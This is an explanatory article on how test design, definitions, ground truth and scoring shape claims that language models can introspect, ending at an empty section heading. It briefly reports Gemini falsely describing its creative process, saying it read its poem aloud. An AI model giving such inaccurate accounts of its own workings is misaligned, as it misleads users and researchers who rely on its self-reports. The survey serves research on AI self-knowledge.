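# How test design changes what counts as introspection in language models

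## What does it mean to test a model's knowledge of itself?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask these programs about themselves: how sure they are, why they gave an answer, what they would do in some situation. The replies are fluent, but researchers disagree about whether any of them rest on introspection, which in humans means noticing one's own thoughts and feelings in a way that nobody else can. Their experiments give conflicting results, and much of the disagreement comes from how they design the tests. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed and say that the capacity, if it exists, depends on the experimental set-up.

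In one type of test item from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the experimenter gives a model the opening "Early in 1931, the" and asks what the second character of its completion would be. The model must answer with only that character, without writing the completion. In a separate conversation that contains no trace of the first, the experimenter asks the same model to complete the sentence. In the published example, the model writes "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct answer to the earlier question was "i".

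The answer "i" is a self-report, which is anything a model says, or shows through a forced choice, about its own behaviour or internal states. "Kingdom of Nejd" is object-level behaviour, which is what the model does when it actually gets the prompt. Here it is also the ground truth against which the tester scores the self-report. A model that forecasts its own object-level behaviour is doing self-prediction.

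The test asks for the second character because a model could answer the more natural question, "What would your completion be?", by ignoring the question and completing the sentence. That would show nothing about self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues also did not let the model write out any reasoning before it answered, because it could then write down "Kingdom" and read off the letter.

### The parts of a model that a test can reach

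A prompt is the text that goes into a model. Software first cuts it into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, one scheme keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these are called its output probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Splitting text into tokens makes the 1931 item harder than it looks. If "Kingdom" is a single token, the letter "i" never appears as a separate unit in the completion, so the model has to get the spelling from somewhere else.

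A setting called temperature controls how the software picks a token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model asked for an animal, with a 60% probability of answering "cat", 30% for "bear" and 10% for "bat". The answer is always "cat" at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the second character is "a" in 70% of answers, because "cat" and "bat" share it, so a perfectly calibrated self-prediction would assign "a" a probability of 70%.

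Most current language models are transformers, which turn a prompt into output probabilities through a series of processing steps called layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer computes a result from this list and adds it back to the list, number by number. Activations change with every prompt, while the model's parameters are set during training and then stay fixed. When researchers talk about a model's internal states, they usually mean activations or patterns in them.

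Binder and colleagues guess that a model might work out its completion for the 1931 item in one layer and extract the letter in a later one. If so, the activations would briefly represent "Kingdom" even though the word never appears in the output, which is why activations matter for this item.

A tester can also change the information available to the model, through fine-tuning or in-context examples. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and it changes the model's parameters. To teach self-prediction, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on roughly 30,000 samples, each pairing a question about the model's behaviour with the correct answer. In-context examples are a few solved cases that the tester puts in the prompt before the real question. They require much less computation and leave the parameters unchanged.

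Researchers can also test for this knowledge without asking the model, by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from the activations. Suppose the property is whether the model's completion will start with a vowel. The researcher runs many prompts, saves the activations for each and records whether the completion started with a vowel. The researcher then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for vowels and low for consonants. If the sum still separates the two on new prompts, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read out, though this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

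A probe gives a graded score, and so does a model if we use the probability it assigns to "yes" instead of the word it prints. Turning these scores into yes-or-no answers requires choosing a cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, avoids that choice. The curve plots the share of true cases above each possible cut-off against the share of false cases above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the true cases are three vowels with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the false cases are two consonants with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The vowel scores higher in five of the six possible vowel-consonant pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate the cases no better than chance, and 1.0 means every true case scores higher than every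 false one.

The AUC can be high even when the printed answers are useless. A model that always says "yes" may still put slightly more probability on "yes" when that is the correct answer, and the AUC reflects this.

### Why a fluent answer is weak evidence

All this would be unnecessary if researchers could take a model's statements about itself at face value. Binder and colleagues point out that people could ask an introspective model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings. They suggest, more speculatively, that its reports might also be evidence about whether it has feelings or desires that matter morally.

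Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing their doubts, moods and reasons. A model can therefore write convincingly about hesitating between two answers whether or not anything like hesitation took place. Van Duijn and colleagues give another reason to discount such self-reports, drawn from work by Murray Shanahan and others on role-play. On that account, a model plays a character, and it can play one that claims to be conscious as easily as one that denies it.

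Models also learn from text about AI systems, so even a true self-description may not come from introspection. When GPT-4o says "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", it is correct, but Binder and colleagues note that it probably got this from its fine-tuning data or the prompt. They treat "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" as a harder case. If training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could reach the same conclusion from that feedback. If it included none, the statement might be introspective. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, testers cannot tell whether it is introspective by reading it and judging whether it sounds right.

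People's reports about themselves are also an unreliable standard. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked. In another experiment, observers given only a summary of the situation were about as accurate about what had influenced a set of judgements as the people who had made them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the comparison with observers is also confounded.

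### What the tester has to decide

Anyone who builds a test has to settle six things:

- what counts as introspection
- what to use as ground truth
- which items to ask
- how to word them
- which outsider, if any, to compare the model with
- how to score the answers

Each of these can turn a pass into a fail without any change to the model, and simple items like the one about 1931 are enough to show how.

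If the model correctly answers "i", Binder and colleagues would call this introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data, could not give the same answer. Other researchers also require the report to be caused by the state it describes, which takes evidence from inside the model. They could accept all the experimental results in *Looking Inward* and still not call the behavior introspection.

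The choice of ground truth can change which answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked to predict the second letter of the animal it would name. At temperature 1, it names "cat" 40% of the time, "bear" 35% and "deer" 25%, so the second letter is "e" in 60% of answers. At temperature 0 it always names "cat", so the second letter is "a". A prediction of "e" is therefore wrong if the tester scores it against the temperature 0 answer, but it is the best guess for an answer sampled at temperature 1. This case is relatively easy because the tester can check the prediction against the model's behaviour. A transcript can't settle whether the model was uncertain or what it was processing at a given moment, so the tester has to construct a ground truth, perhaps from output probabilities or a probe, or by planting a known state in the activations.

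A correct answer is better evidence of self-knowledge on some questions than on others. "What is the second digit of 9 × 4?" has the same form as the question about 1931, but as Binder and colleagues observe, many models would give the same answer, because anyone can work it out. Correct answers are also weaker evidence when a model's behavior is lopsided. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can score 80% on "Would your answer be odd or even?" by always saying "even". Testers call this score the most-common-answer baseline, and Binder and colleagues count a model as having failed if it does no better.

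It is hard to word a question about a model's own behavior neutrally. In the main text of *Looking Inward*, the question begins "Suppose you were asked the following". The full prompts in its appendix begin "Previously, you were asked the following question", though the conversation contains no such exchange. A model might well treat these wordings differently, because the first calls for a prediction while the second appears to call for a memory. The full prompt also includes a worked example (for a response of "abc", the answer would be "b") and an instruction to reply with that character only. Without such help, a model may answer wrongly only because it misunderstood the format.

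The outside comparison is the machine counterpart of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Suppose a model predicts its own behavior correctly 60% of the time. That score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a different model predicts the same behavior equally well, the score is no evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. The result depends heavily on which outside model is used. A strong model fine-tuned on thousands of the target's answers is much harder to beat than a weak model that has never seen them.

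Scoring rules also affect the result. Models sometimes refuse, saying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues count such a refusal as a wrong answer. If the object-level response breaks the rules, they drop the item, since no prediction could have been correct. Both rules are reasonable, but others are possible. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 80% of the rest right scores 40% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are left out. With a most-common-answer baseline of 50%, the same transcripts are a failure under one rule and a clear success under the other.

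## What counts as introspection, and what test does each definition imply?

A scoring rule is only useful once the tester has decided what a high score would show, which depends on how they define introspection. Language model researchers have published at least six definitions. These differ on whether a state must cause the report that describes it and whether the model must outperform an outside observer. Some also require the model to represent its own states, not just use them.

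### How people might know their own minds

Philosophers disagree about human introspection in much the same way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sorts the main accounts into two families. In the first, people know their mental states by forming representations of them. David Armstrong and William Lycan compared this to perception, with an inner sense that scans the mind roughly as the eyes scan a room. In David Rosenthal's version, the representation is a higher-order thought. You know that you are annoyed because you have a thought about your annoyance.

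The other family of accounts treats self-knowledge as indirect. Peter Carruthers argues that people infer their own states by the same means they use to read other people. A man who notices that he has checked his phone six times in ten minutes may conclude that he is nervous, and a friend watching him may conclude the same. Alex Byrne defends transparency, the view that you answer "do I believe p?" by asking whether p is true. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you will probably think about the forecast and the clouds, not about your beliefs.

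Transparency complicates tests of introspection. A model can correctly answer "Would you say that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" by working out whether Canberra is the capital. Byrne could call that self-knowledge, while a believer in inner sense would see an ordinary geography question, and the model's answer would be the same on both views.

### An accurate report with a causal link

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, side with the indirect accounts. They propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They use "internal" broadly, for processes hidden from the user, and avoid "mental" so that the definition does not imply consciousness.

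To test for introspection under this causal definition, an experimenter varies a state and checks whether the model's report changes with it. Any causal route from the state to the report counts, including one through text the model has already written. In the positive example, the model writes a sentence and then judges from its style whether the sampling temperature was high or low. A correct answer qualifies because the temperature affects the style, which in turn affects the judgement.

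For their negative example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which is plainly false. Other parts of the reply were vaguer, and Comșa and Shanahan concede that a charitable reader could match some of them to real processing, such as activations that represent the features of elephants. They still reject the report as introspection, because the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

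Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, then shows him the thermometer when he wakes and asks whether he has a fever. He reads it and says yes. His report is accurate, and his fever caused it by way of the thermometer, but he has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have learned about the fever in the same way.

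### Doing better than an outsider

Song and colleagues define introspection as any process through which an AI learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no "special knowledge of the situation". A model that can judge its temperature only by generating text and looking at the style fails this test, because an outsider can prompt it and do the same. The model would pass if it could read the setting from its internal configuration while an outsider needed a probe that took more computation.

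The process does not have to be perfectly reliable. The relevant measure is the amount of computation, so inefficient hardware makes no difference. Song and colleagues would also consider excluding very low-level states, because a shortcut to the value of a single neuron does not seem like introspection.

The test compares the model with an outsider that has the same information. It is hard to complete because the model must beat "any" such outsider, and an experimenter can only try some of them. A model that beats all of those might still lose to a method nobody thought of. (The paper's abstract has a looser wording, in which the process only has to beat "one" outsider.) The experimenter also has to decide what the outsider may do. If the outsider could ask the model and copy its answer, no model would ever pass.

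Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow, logically or inductively, from one's training data. Under the exact definition, a model, M1, must answer correctly when asked about such a fact. The outsider here is a stronger model, M2, which must fail to answer the same question correctly even with M1's training data, whether used for fine-tuning or as in-context examples. The definition does not limit M2's computing budget or specify how M1 gets its answer.

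Nobody can run this test as written, because it would require giving one large model another's entire training set. Binder and colleagues instead train M2 on examples of M1's behaviour and assume these examples are roughly as good as the full training set. They then compare M1's predictions of its own behaviour (self-prediction) with M2's predictions of M1's behaviour (cross-prediction). If M1 predicts more accurately, that is evidence of introspection only to the extent that the assumption holds.

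Lindsey (2026) objects in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this definition does not exclude facts a model infers by reading its own outputs. For example, a model that has just written three rude replies could report that it is being rude, a fact its training data would not contain. The objection is fair for the one-sentence version of the definition but mostly does not apply to the two-part version, because M2 gets the same question and any earlier replies in the conversation, and could draw the same inference.

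In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to cover several kinds of introspection with one formula. They write a model's policy as π(a|s), the probability that it produces the next word a after the text s, and pick some function f of that policy, such as the second word of the model's reply. The model is f-introspective if it can directly compute f(π(a|s), s) with high accuracy. They call this policy introspection, or mechanistic introspection if f also takes the model's parameters θ as an input, as it would for a question about activations or circuits.

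On this approach a model is never simply introspective. It is introspective about something, and it could easily be so for its second word but not for its tenth. Naphade and colleagues distinguish three kinds of f:

- Short-term functions average some property over the next K words, for example how toxic they are.
- Long-term functions do the same over a much longer stretch, to catch things like a gradual change of persona.
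- Inverse functions run backwards, from a given output to the hidden prompt that makes it most probable.

In the tests, too, the model may not write out any reasoning. The tests use open-ended tasks on which different models give different responses, and they compare each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. The definition does not include that comparison. If f is the second digit of the model's answer to 9 × 4, a model that says "6" is f-introspective, and so is practically every other model. The comparison excludes such cases, so the test is stricter than the definition.

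### What has to happen inside the model

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says that a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria. One is accuracy. Another is grounding, which means that the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description. For example, a model may call itself a transformer because training taught it to, and this statement is accurate but ungrounded because the model has not inspected its architecture.

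The third criterion, internality, requires the causal influence to stay inside the model rather than pass through its written output. Suppose an experimenter pushes a model to obsess over some topic, and after a few sentences the model remarks that it seems obsessed. It may have noticed by reading what it wrote, as any reader could. Comșa and Shanahan would still count this as introspection. Lindsey does not, which is partly why Lindsey prefers Song and colleagues' definition to Comșa and Shanahan's.

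Lindsey requires metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must have registered the fact about its state internally, before or during the report. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". It starts with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The report is accurate and grounded, and it doesn't rely on the model reading its earlier output. But it fails this requirement because the model didn't recognize its own state until the word came out.

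Testing these criteria requires an intervention. Lindsey uses concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations while it runs, and checks whether the model's reports change to match. For the last criterion, Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Injecting "love" does not by itself make the model say "yes", so that answer seems to require an extra step in which the model recognises that an unexpected thought is present. Lindsey says this is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

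Singh and colleagues require any evidence for introspection in the strong, inner-sense family to meet two conditions. One is privileged access, which they take to mean that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. They test this by training a simple classifier on the input and checking whether it does as well as the model. The other is second-order computation, where the model represents something about its own representations, for example that its answer was a guess.

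They argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because a language model uses its hidden states for everything it does. A model uses its activations to label a film review as negative, but nobody says it is introspecting on its representations of sentiment. The same is true when the label is defined in terms of the activations themselves, because the model may still produce it by ordinary processing, and one state can rise and fall with another without being about it.

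Singh and colleagues compare introspection with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as their types, and act on the descriptions. Transformers use their hidden states, and the dispute is over whether they also do something like obtaining descriptions of those states and acting on them.

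Singh and colleagues' best example is a simple hypothetical rule in which injecting a vector increases the norm (overall size) of a hidden state, and a high norm directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". This rule could detect interventions very reliably. A bimetallic strip also bends reliably with temperature, but we gain little by saying that it represents temperature unless something uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Singh and colleagues take this point from the philosopher William Ramsey.

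### Four hard cases

Which of these four cases count as introspection depends on the definition. In the first, GPT-4o says "I am GPT-4o". In the second, a model trained on thousands of cautious choices has stored the fact "I avoid risk" and retrieves it when asked. In the third, a model has to give the second character of its completion, so it silently works out the completion and picks out the letter. The fourth is the rule that reports "altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold.

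The researchers gave some of these verdicts themselves. The others follow from the wording of their definitions, though sometimes only under one interpretation.

| Definition | "I am GPT-4o" | Stored fact about a habit | Silent simulation | Norm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | No | No, if M2 can infer the habit from the same data | Yes, if M2 cannot match it | Yes |
| Comșa and Shanahan | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
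| Song and colleagues | No | Depends on the cost of sampling choices | Depends on whether the outsider can run the model | Probably not |
| Lindsey | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Naphade and colleagues | No | Yes, if retrieving counts as computing | Yes | Yes, as mechanistic introspection |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

None of these definitions counts "I am GPT-4o" as introspection, but the reasons differ. Binder and colleagues object to where the model probably got the name. Comșa and Shanahan would object that the statement isn't linked to an internal state, and a product name isn't really an internal state to begin with.

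A model might say "I avoid risk" by recalling a fact stored during training. Training produced both the habit of avoiding risk and the statement about it, but the habit does not cause the statement. If someone later made the model reckless without changing the stored fact, it would still say "I avoid risk", so the report fails Lindsey's grounding criterion. One could argue that a shared cause is a kind of causal link, but Comșa and Shanahan say the report should also be based on the model's internal activity when it makes the report.

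Singh and colleagues discuss a real experiment with this problem, in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose according to random hidden weights and then asked the models for the weights. An outsider can't work out the weights from a single conversation but can estimate them by sampling many of the model's choices, and Singh and colleagues say that Song and colleagues have in mind an outsider who can do this sampling. Sampling hundreds of choices, though, takes far more computation than retrieving one stored fact. If we apply the rule about computation strictly, retrieving the fact might count as introspection after all, which seems wrong.

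Silent simulation is the most important case because Binder and colleagues suggest it as the mechanism behind their results. Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling or self-simulation, since it gives the model information about what it would do rather than about its current state. Singh and colleagues accept that it involves privileged access but don't consider it second-order, because the model takes the letter from the simulated answer rather than from a representation of that answer. Naphade and colleagues ban simulation only when the model writes it out.

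Song and colleagues cite the work of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, but it may fit their definition less well than they suggest. An outsider who can run the model on the prompt "Early in 1931, the" gets the completion itself, using about as much computation as asking the model to predict it. Binder and colleagues admit that running the model would be simpler. A model that predicts its completion by silently simulating it therefore meets the definition only if the outsider can't run the model.

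The threshold rule meets the lightweight definition, since its reports are true and the altered state causes them. It also meets Binder and colleagues' definition, because M2 could not learn from any amount of training data that somebody had just altered M1's activations. But an outsider with access to the activations could measure the norm with as little computation, which is a problem under Song and colleagues' definition. The rule meets Lindsey's first three criteria. On the fourth, Lindsey argues that a model must have recognised its state in some way to answer "yes", even if it recognised only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues reply that a threshold can produce the "yes" without any recognition.

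### Thin or thick?

Comșa and Shanahan defend their thin definition partly on the grounds that the nature of human introspection is disputed. The orthodox view is that introspection is immediate and gives people privileged access to their minds, but many philosophers and psychologists doubt both claims. If humans know their own minds by inference, it would be strange to say that a model cannot introspect because it uses inference too. A definition that does not depend on that debate is also easier to test, because the experimenter can trace how a state leads to a report without positing a "mysterious" faculty.

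There is also a practical argument for the lightweight definition. A model could estimate its uncertainty by generating several answers to a question in the background and measuring how similar they are, and then say how confident it is. That would be useful, and it would count as introspection under this definition.

Song and colleagues answer that an outside program could sample the answers and compare them just as well. They think people want introspection in AI because it would let them do without external evaluators, and a self-report that an evaluator could match does not help with that. This holds even if the model does the sampling out of sight, because anyone else can use the same method. The reply is strong because it does not depend on anyone's intuitions about the word "introspection". It shows that meeting the thin definition would not give us the main thing we wanted, but it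 does not show that the definition is wrong.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that thin definitions count ordinary self-regulation as introspection. Zakharova's main target is François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's definition, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use that information to control its behaviour. For example, the thermostats in a smart heating system might monitor each room, coordinate with one another and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors its own states, acts on them and reports them, but no one thinks it introspects.

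Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat's states are not mental. Zakharova answers that their definition requires only that the monitored states be mental, not that the system represent them as mental, so a system could monitor mental and non-mental states in exactly the same way. Under that definition, a person could introspect by checking a thermostat if its readings happened to track their moods closely.

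Kammerer and Frankish's definition excludes a scientist who learns about their own mind by applying a theory to brain scans. But according to Zakharova, they never explain how introspection differs from mere self-regulation. They also admit that their definition covers processes many people would not call introspective, so part of this dispute is about how to use the word "introspection".

Zakharova also requires an introspecting system to be a subject that persists over time, which a chat history cannot provide. The system must also have what Sydney Shoemaker called immunity to error through misidentification. If you feel hungry, you may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but you cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is you or someone else. A model that judges its temperature from a piece of text can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because another model might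 have written the text.

Experimenters can test this second demand by giving a model text from other models and checking whether it judges its own text more accurately, as Zakharova suggests. The demand also seems less damaging to reports based on activations rather than text. It is much less clear what experiment would bear on the demand for a persistent subject.

### Whether behaviour could ever be enough

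Singh and colleagues largely accept the objection that no answer a model gives could satisfy the most demanding definitions of introspection. They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also say that passing their own, stricter version of the injection test would not show that a model represents its own states.

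Their defence is that researchers can in principle inspect every computation in a language model, whereas psychologists have to infer mental mechanisms from behavioural experiments. If a feature in the activations represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and later processing should use it, for instance to make the model hedge. The experimenter should also test whether the feature merely tracks the activation norm, by raising the norm without intervening and by intervening without raising the norm. If the feature follows the norm both times, it detects the norm rather than abnormality.

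Singh and colleagues call even this evidence defeasible, but it is much better than a detection score. They describe *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, as a first step towards such evidence. The main obstacle is access. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same Claude models because researchers outside Anthropic cannot access those models' activations.

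## What is a self-report checked against?

Most tests use a model's behaviour as ground truth, mainly because researchers who cannot see inside a model can still run it. If a model predicts that its completion of some sentence will start with a vowel, anyone with access to the model can give it the sentence and check. People who disagree about what introspection is or how transformers work will still accept the result.

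No comparable check exists for what a model believes, wants or is computing. A probe might find a pattern in the activations that is strong whenever a model accepts a claim, but researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that pattern is a belief. A complete account of a model's workings might settle such disagreements, but two leading teams have stopped seeking one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks.

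Even when a self-report is checked against behaviour, it helps to keep a record of the measured behaviour. Companies change and withdraw their models, so a prediction that is correct in March may be wrong by June. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. They published the measurements as the reference for their findings because anyone who reruns the closed models later may get different results.

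### What behaviour leaves out

Different internal states can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two models both reply "I'm not sure" when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso. The first doesn't know the answer. The second has it, Ouagadougou, in a form that a probe could read, but training has made it cautious about geography. Both would be right to predict that they would say "I'm not sure", but only the first would be right to add that this is because it doesn't know the answer. Identical transcripts wouldn't show which model was right. A tester could offer four options and see which model picks Ouagadougou, but this works only if the difference between the states affects some other behaviour.

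Testers can still settle some claims about causes by observing behaviour. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) counts descriptions of what a model writes as behavioural, along with descriptions of how its output changes when somebody changes the input. In Li's example, a medical model reports that the user's suggestion is influencing its diagnosis. A tester can check this report by deleting the suggestion and running the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the suggestion mattered. Rerunning the model helps much less with checking what Li calls mechanistic descriptions, which concern the model's features, circuits or parameters.

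Some reports have no behavioural counterpart. If a model says that it is suffering, there may be nothing it would do differently if it were not. Binder and colleagues accept that the truth about such states might be hard to establish, and suggest that testers may have to rely on models generalising from questions with checkable answers to questions without them. But nobody could check whether this had worked. Their own trained models also showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge, which did have checkable answers. Ferrara (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a true report and a merely plausible one get the same score if the tester has no reference to check them against.

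### Which behaviour?

Testers who agree to check self-reports against behaviour still have to say which behaviour they mean. In the earlier example, the model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so its second letter is "a" 70% of the time. If we ask it about the second letter, we might get three different reports: "a", "e" and "70% a".

We can compare a letter with a percentage by treating "a" as a claim that the probability of "a" is 100%, and "e" as a claim that it is 0%. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the target, and it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A target that is a single output counts as 1 if its second letter is "a" and 0 if it is "e".

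| Report | Most likely output ("cat") | One sample, if it is "bear" | Average over many samples | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "70% a" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0 |
| "e" | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The report "a" is best when checked against the model's most likely output, while "70% a" is best when checked against the full distribution, where it gets a perfect score. If the tester draws only one sample, there is a 30% chance that it is "bear", in which case "e" beats both other reports even though it is the worst guess about the model.

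Averaging over many samples gives the same ranking as the full distribution. For "70% a", the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Every figure in that column is 0.21 higher than the one to its right, because the draw is random and even a well-informed report cannot predict it.

Many tests would not distinguish the top two reports. If the model has to reply with one letter, it will output "a" whether it has access to its odds or only to its favourite animal.

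Binder and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main accuracy scores and 20 samples per prompt at temperature 1 to measure calibration. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. If the true rate of answers with an "a" is 70%, the measured rate will usually fall between 50% and 90%. Blandfort and Pawar deal with this by estimating a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the errors in the measured rates. Without this ceiling, a low score could mean that the model does not know its own behaviour or that the tester has not measured it well enough.

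It seems sensible to match the target to how people will use the model, since none of these targets is correct in general. A test for a chatbot that runs at temperature 1, for example, should probably score predictions of the model's distribution of answers.

### Alternatives to behaviour

Output probabilities are the closest alternative, since the samples are drawn from them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used them to measure what models know about grammar, and found that they agreed only weakly with the same models' answers to direct questions. The models may have been unable to report what they knew, or the probability of a sentence may measure something other than the knowledge a model uses to answer questions. Outsiders also cannot get these probabilities for most commercial models.

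Another option is to ask a model whether it will get a question right, and then mark its answer. Binder and colleagues note that the result depends partly on facts about the world. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back to Astana in 2022. A model whose training data ends in 2021 may accurately report that it is certain the capital is Nur-Sultan, but the tester will mark it as overconfident. Outsiders can also predict a model's results well, because some subjects are hard for every model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in their capability test was specific to the individual model.

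Labels computed from activations seem to measure the model's internal state more directly. The experimenter picks a direction in the activations, labels each input by whether it scores high or low along that direction, and asks the model to predict the label. The labels are exact, but it may be unclear whether the direction represents anything the model uses. Singh and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict such labels from the text alone.

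Experimenters can also create a state instead of looking for one, as Lindsey did with concept injection and Plunkett's team did with hidden preferences. Ferrara describes this kind of ground truth as "imposed rather than inferred", since the experimenter knows what changed, where and by how much. It is less clear what state the change produces in the model. Adding a vector for "ocean" may not put the model in the same state as writing about the sea would. When one component is damaged, other parts of the model sometimes compensate, so even a strong intervention can have little effect on the output. Even if a model notices a planted state, it might not notice states that arise without intervention.

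Researchers may not even need to score the content of a report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a test of whether a report and the reported behaviour share a mechanistic cause. So far, the method can tell groups of models apart but not individual ones.

### Interpretability results as ground truth

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) checks models' explanations against ground truth from interpretability tools. The researchers fine-tuned "explainer" models to answer three types of question about a "target" model, and compared explainers that began as copies of the target with explainers that began as other models.

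In the first type of question, the explainer has to describe what a feature represents. A feature here is a direction in the activations that is strongly active on certain kinds of text. If one is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The explainer receives the feature as a vector, placed where a word would normally go. The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions, which a language model wrote after looking at example texts that activate each feature.

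The second type concerns activation patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, the target's input is "Paris is the capital of", but the experimenter replaces its activations at one position and a block of layers with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In the third type, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer must predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

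When the target was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B got 64% of the patching outcomes exactly right, compared with 54% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. On hints, the scores were 83% and 58%. Qwen3-8B without this training got 5% on patching and 9% on hints, so it had to learn the task before it could show any self-knowledge.

The results for features are harder to interpret. Another language model scored how well each explainer's descriptions matched the database, out of 100. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, its trained copy scored 76 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the target's activations into its own format, and 74 when it started with a translation that Li and colleagues had already trained.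 Li and colleagues suggest that explainers do better when their activations resemble the target's. Part of a model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from a shared format, which its close relatives can also have.

The answer key also had a problem. A second scoring method gives a description to a simulator, a model that predicts where in a text the feature will be active, and measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. The trained copy's descriptions scored 45 on this measure, slightly higher than the 43 scored by the supposedly correct descriptions it had learned from.

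Li and colleagues then reviewed 100 of the explainer's descriptions that the judge had given a zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to bad labels in the database and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active so rarely that there was little evidence to work from. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer. In one case, a feature was active on phrases like "rather than", and the explainer correctly said that it marked contrasts. The judge gave this description a zero because the database wrongly described the feature as being about technical and computational terms.

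They conclude that the automatic scores may understate how good the explainer is. That is true of the scores of zero, but they did not check the high scores in the same way. An explainer that has learned the labeller's habits could get full marks for repeating a wrong description, and nobody knows how often this happened.

Patching and hint removal avoid this weakness because their ground truth is what the target did after a definite change, which doesn't depend on a description being correct. In that sense, their questions are still about behaviour, though patching produces that behaviour in a way ordinary users can't. Feature descriptions provide the most information about what the model represents, but their ground truth is the least reliable of the three.

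### When the target moves

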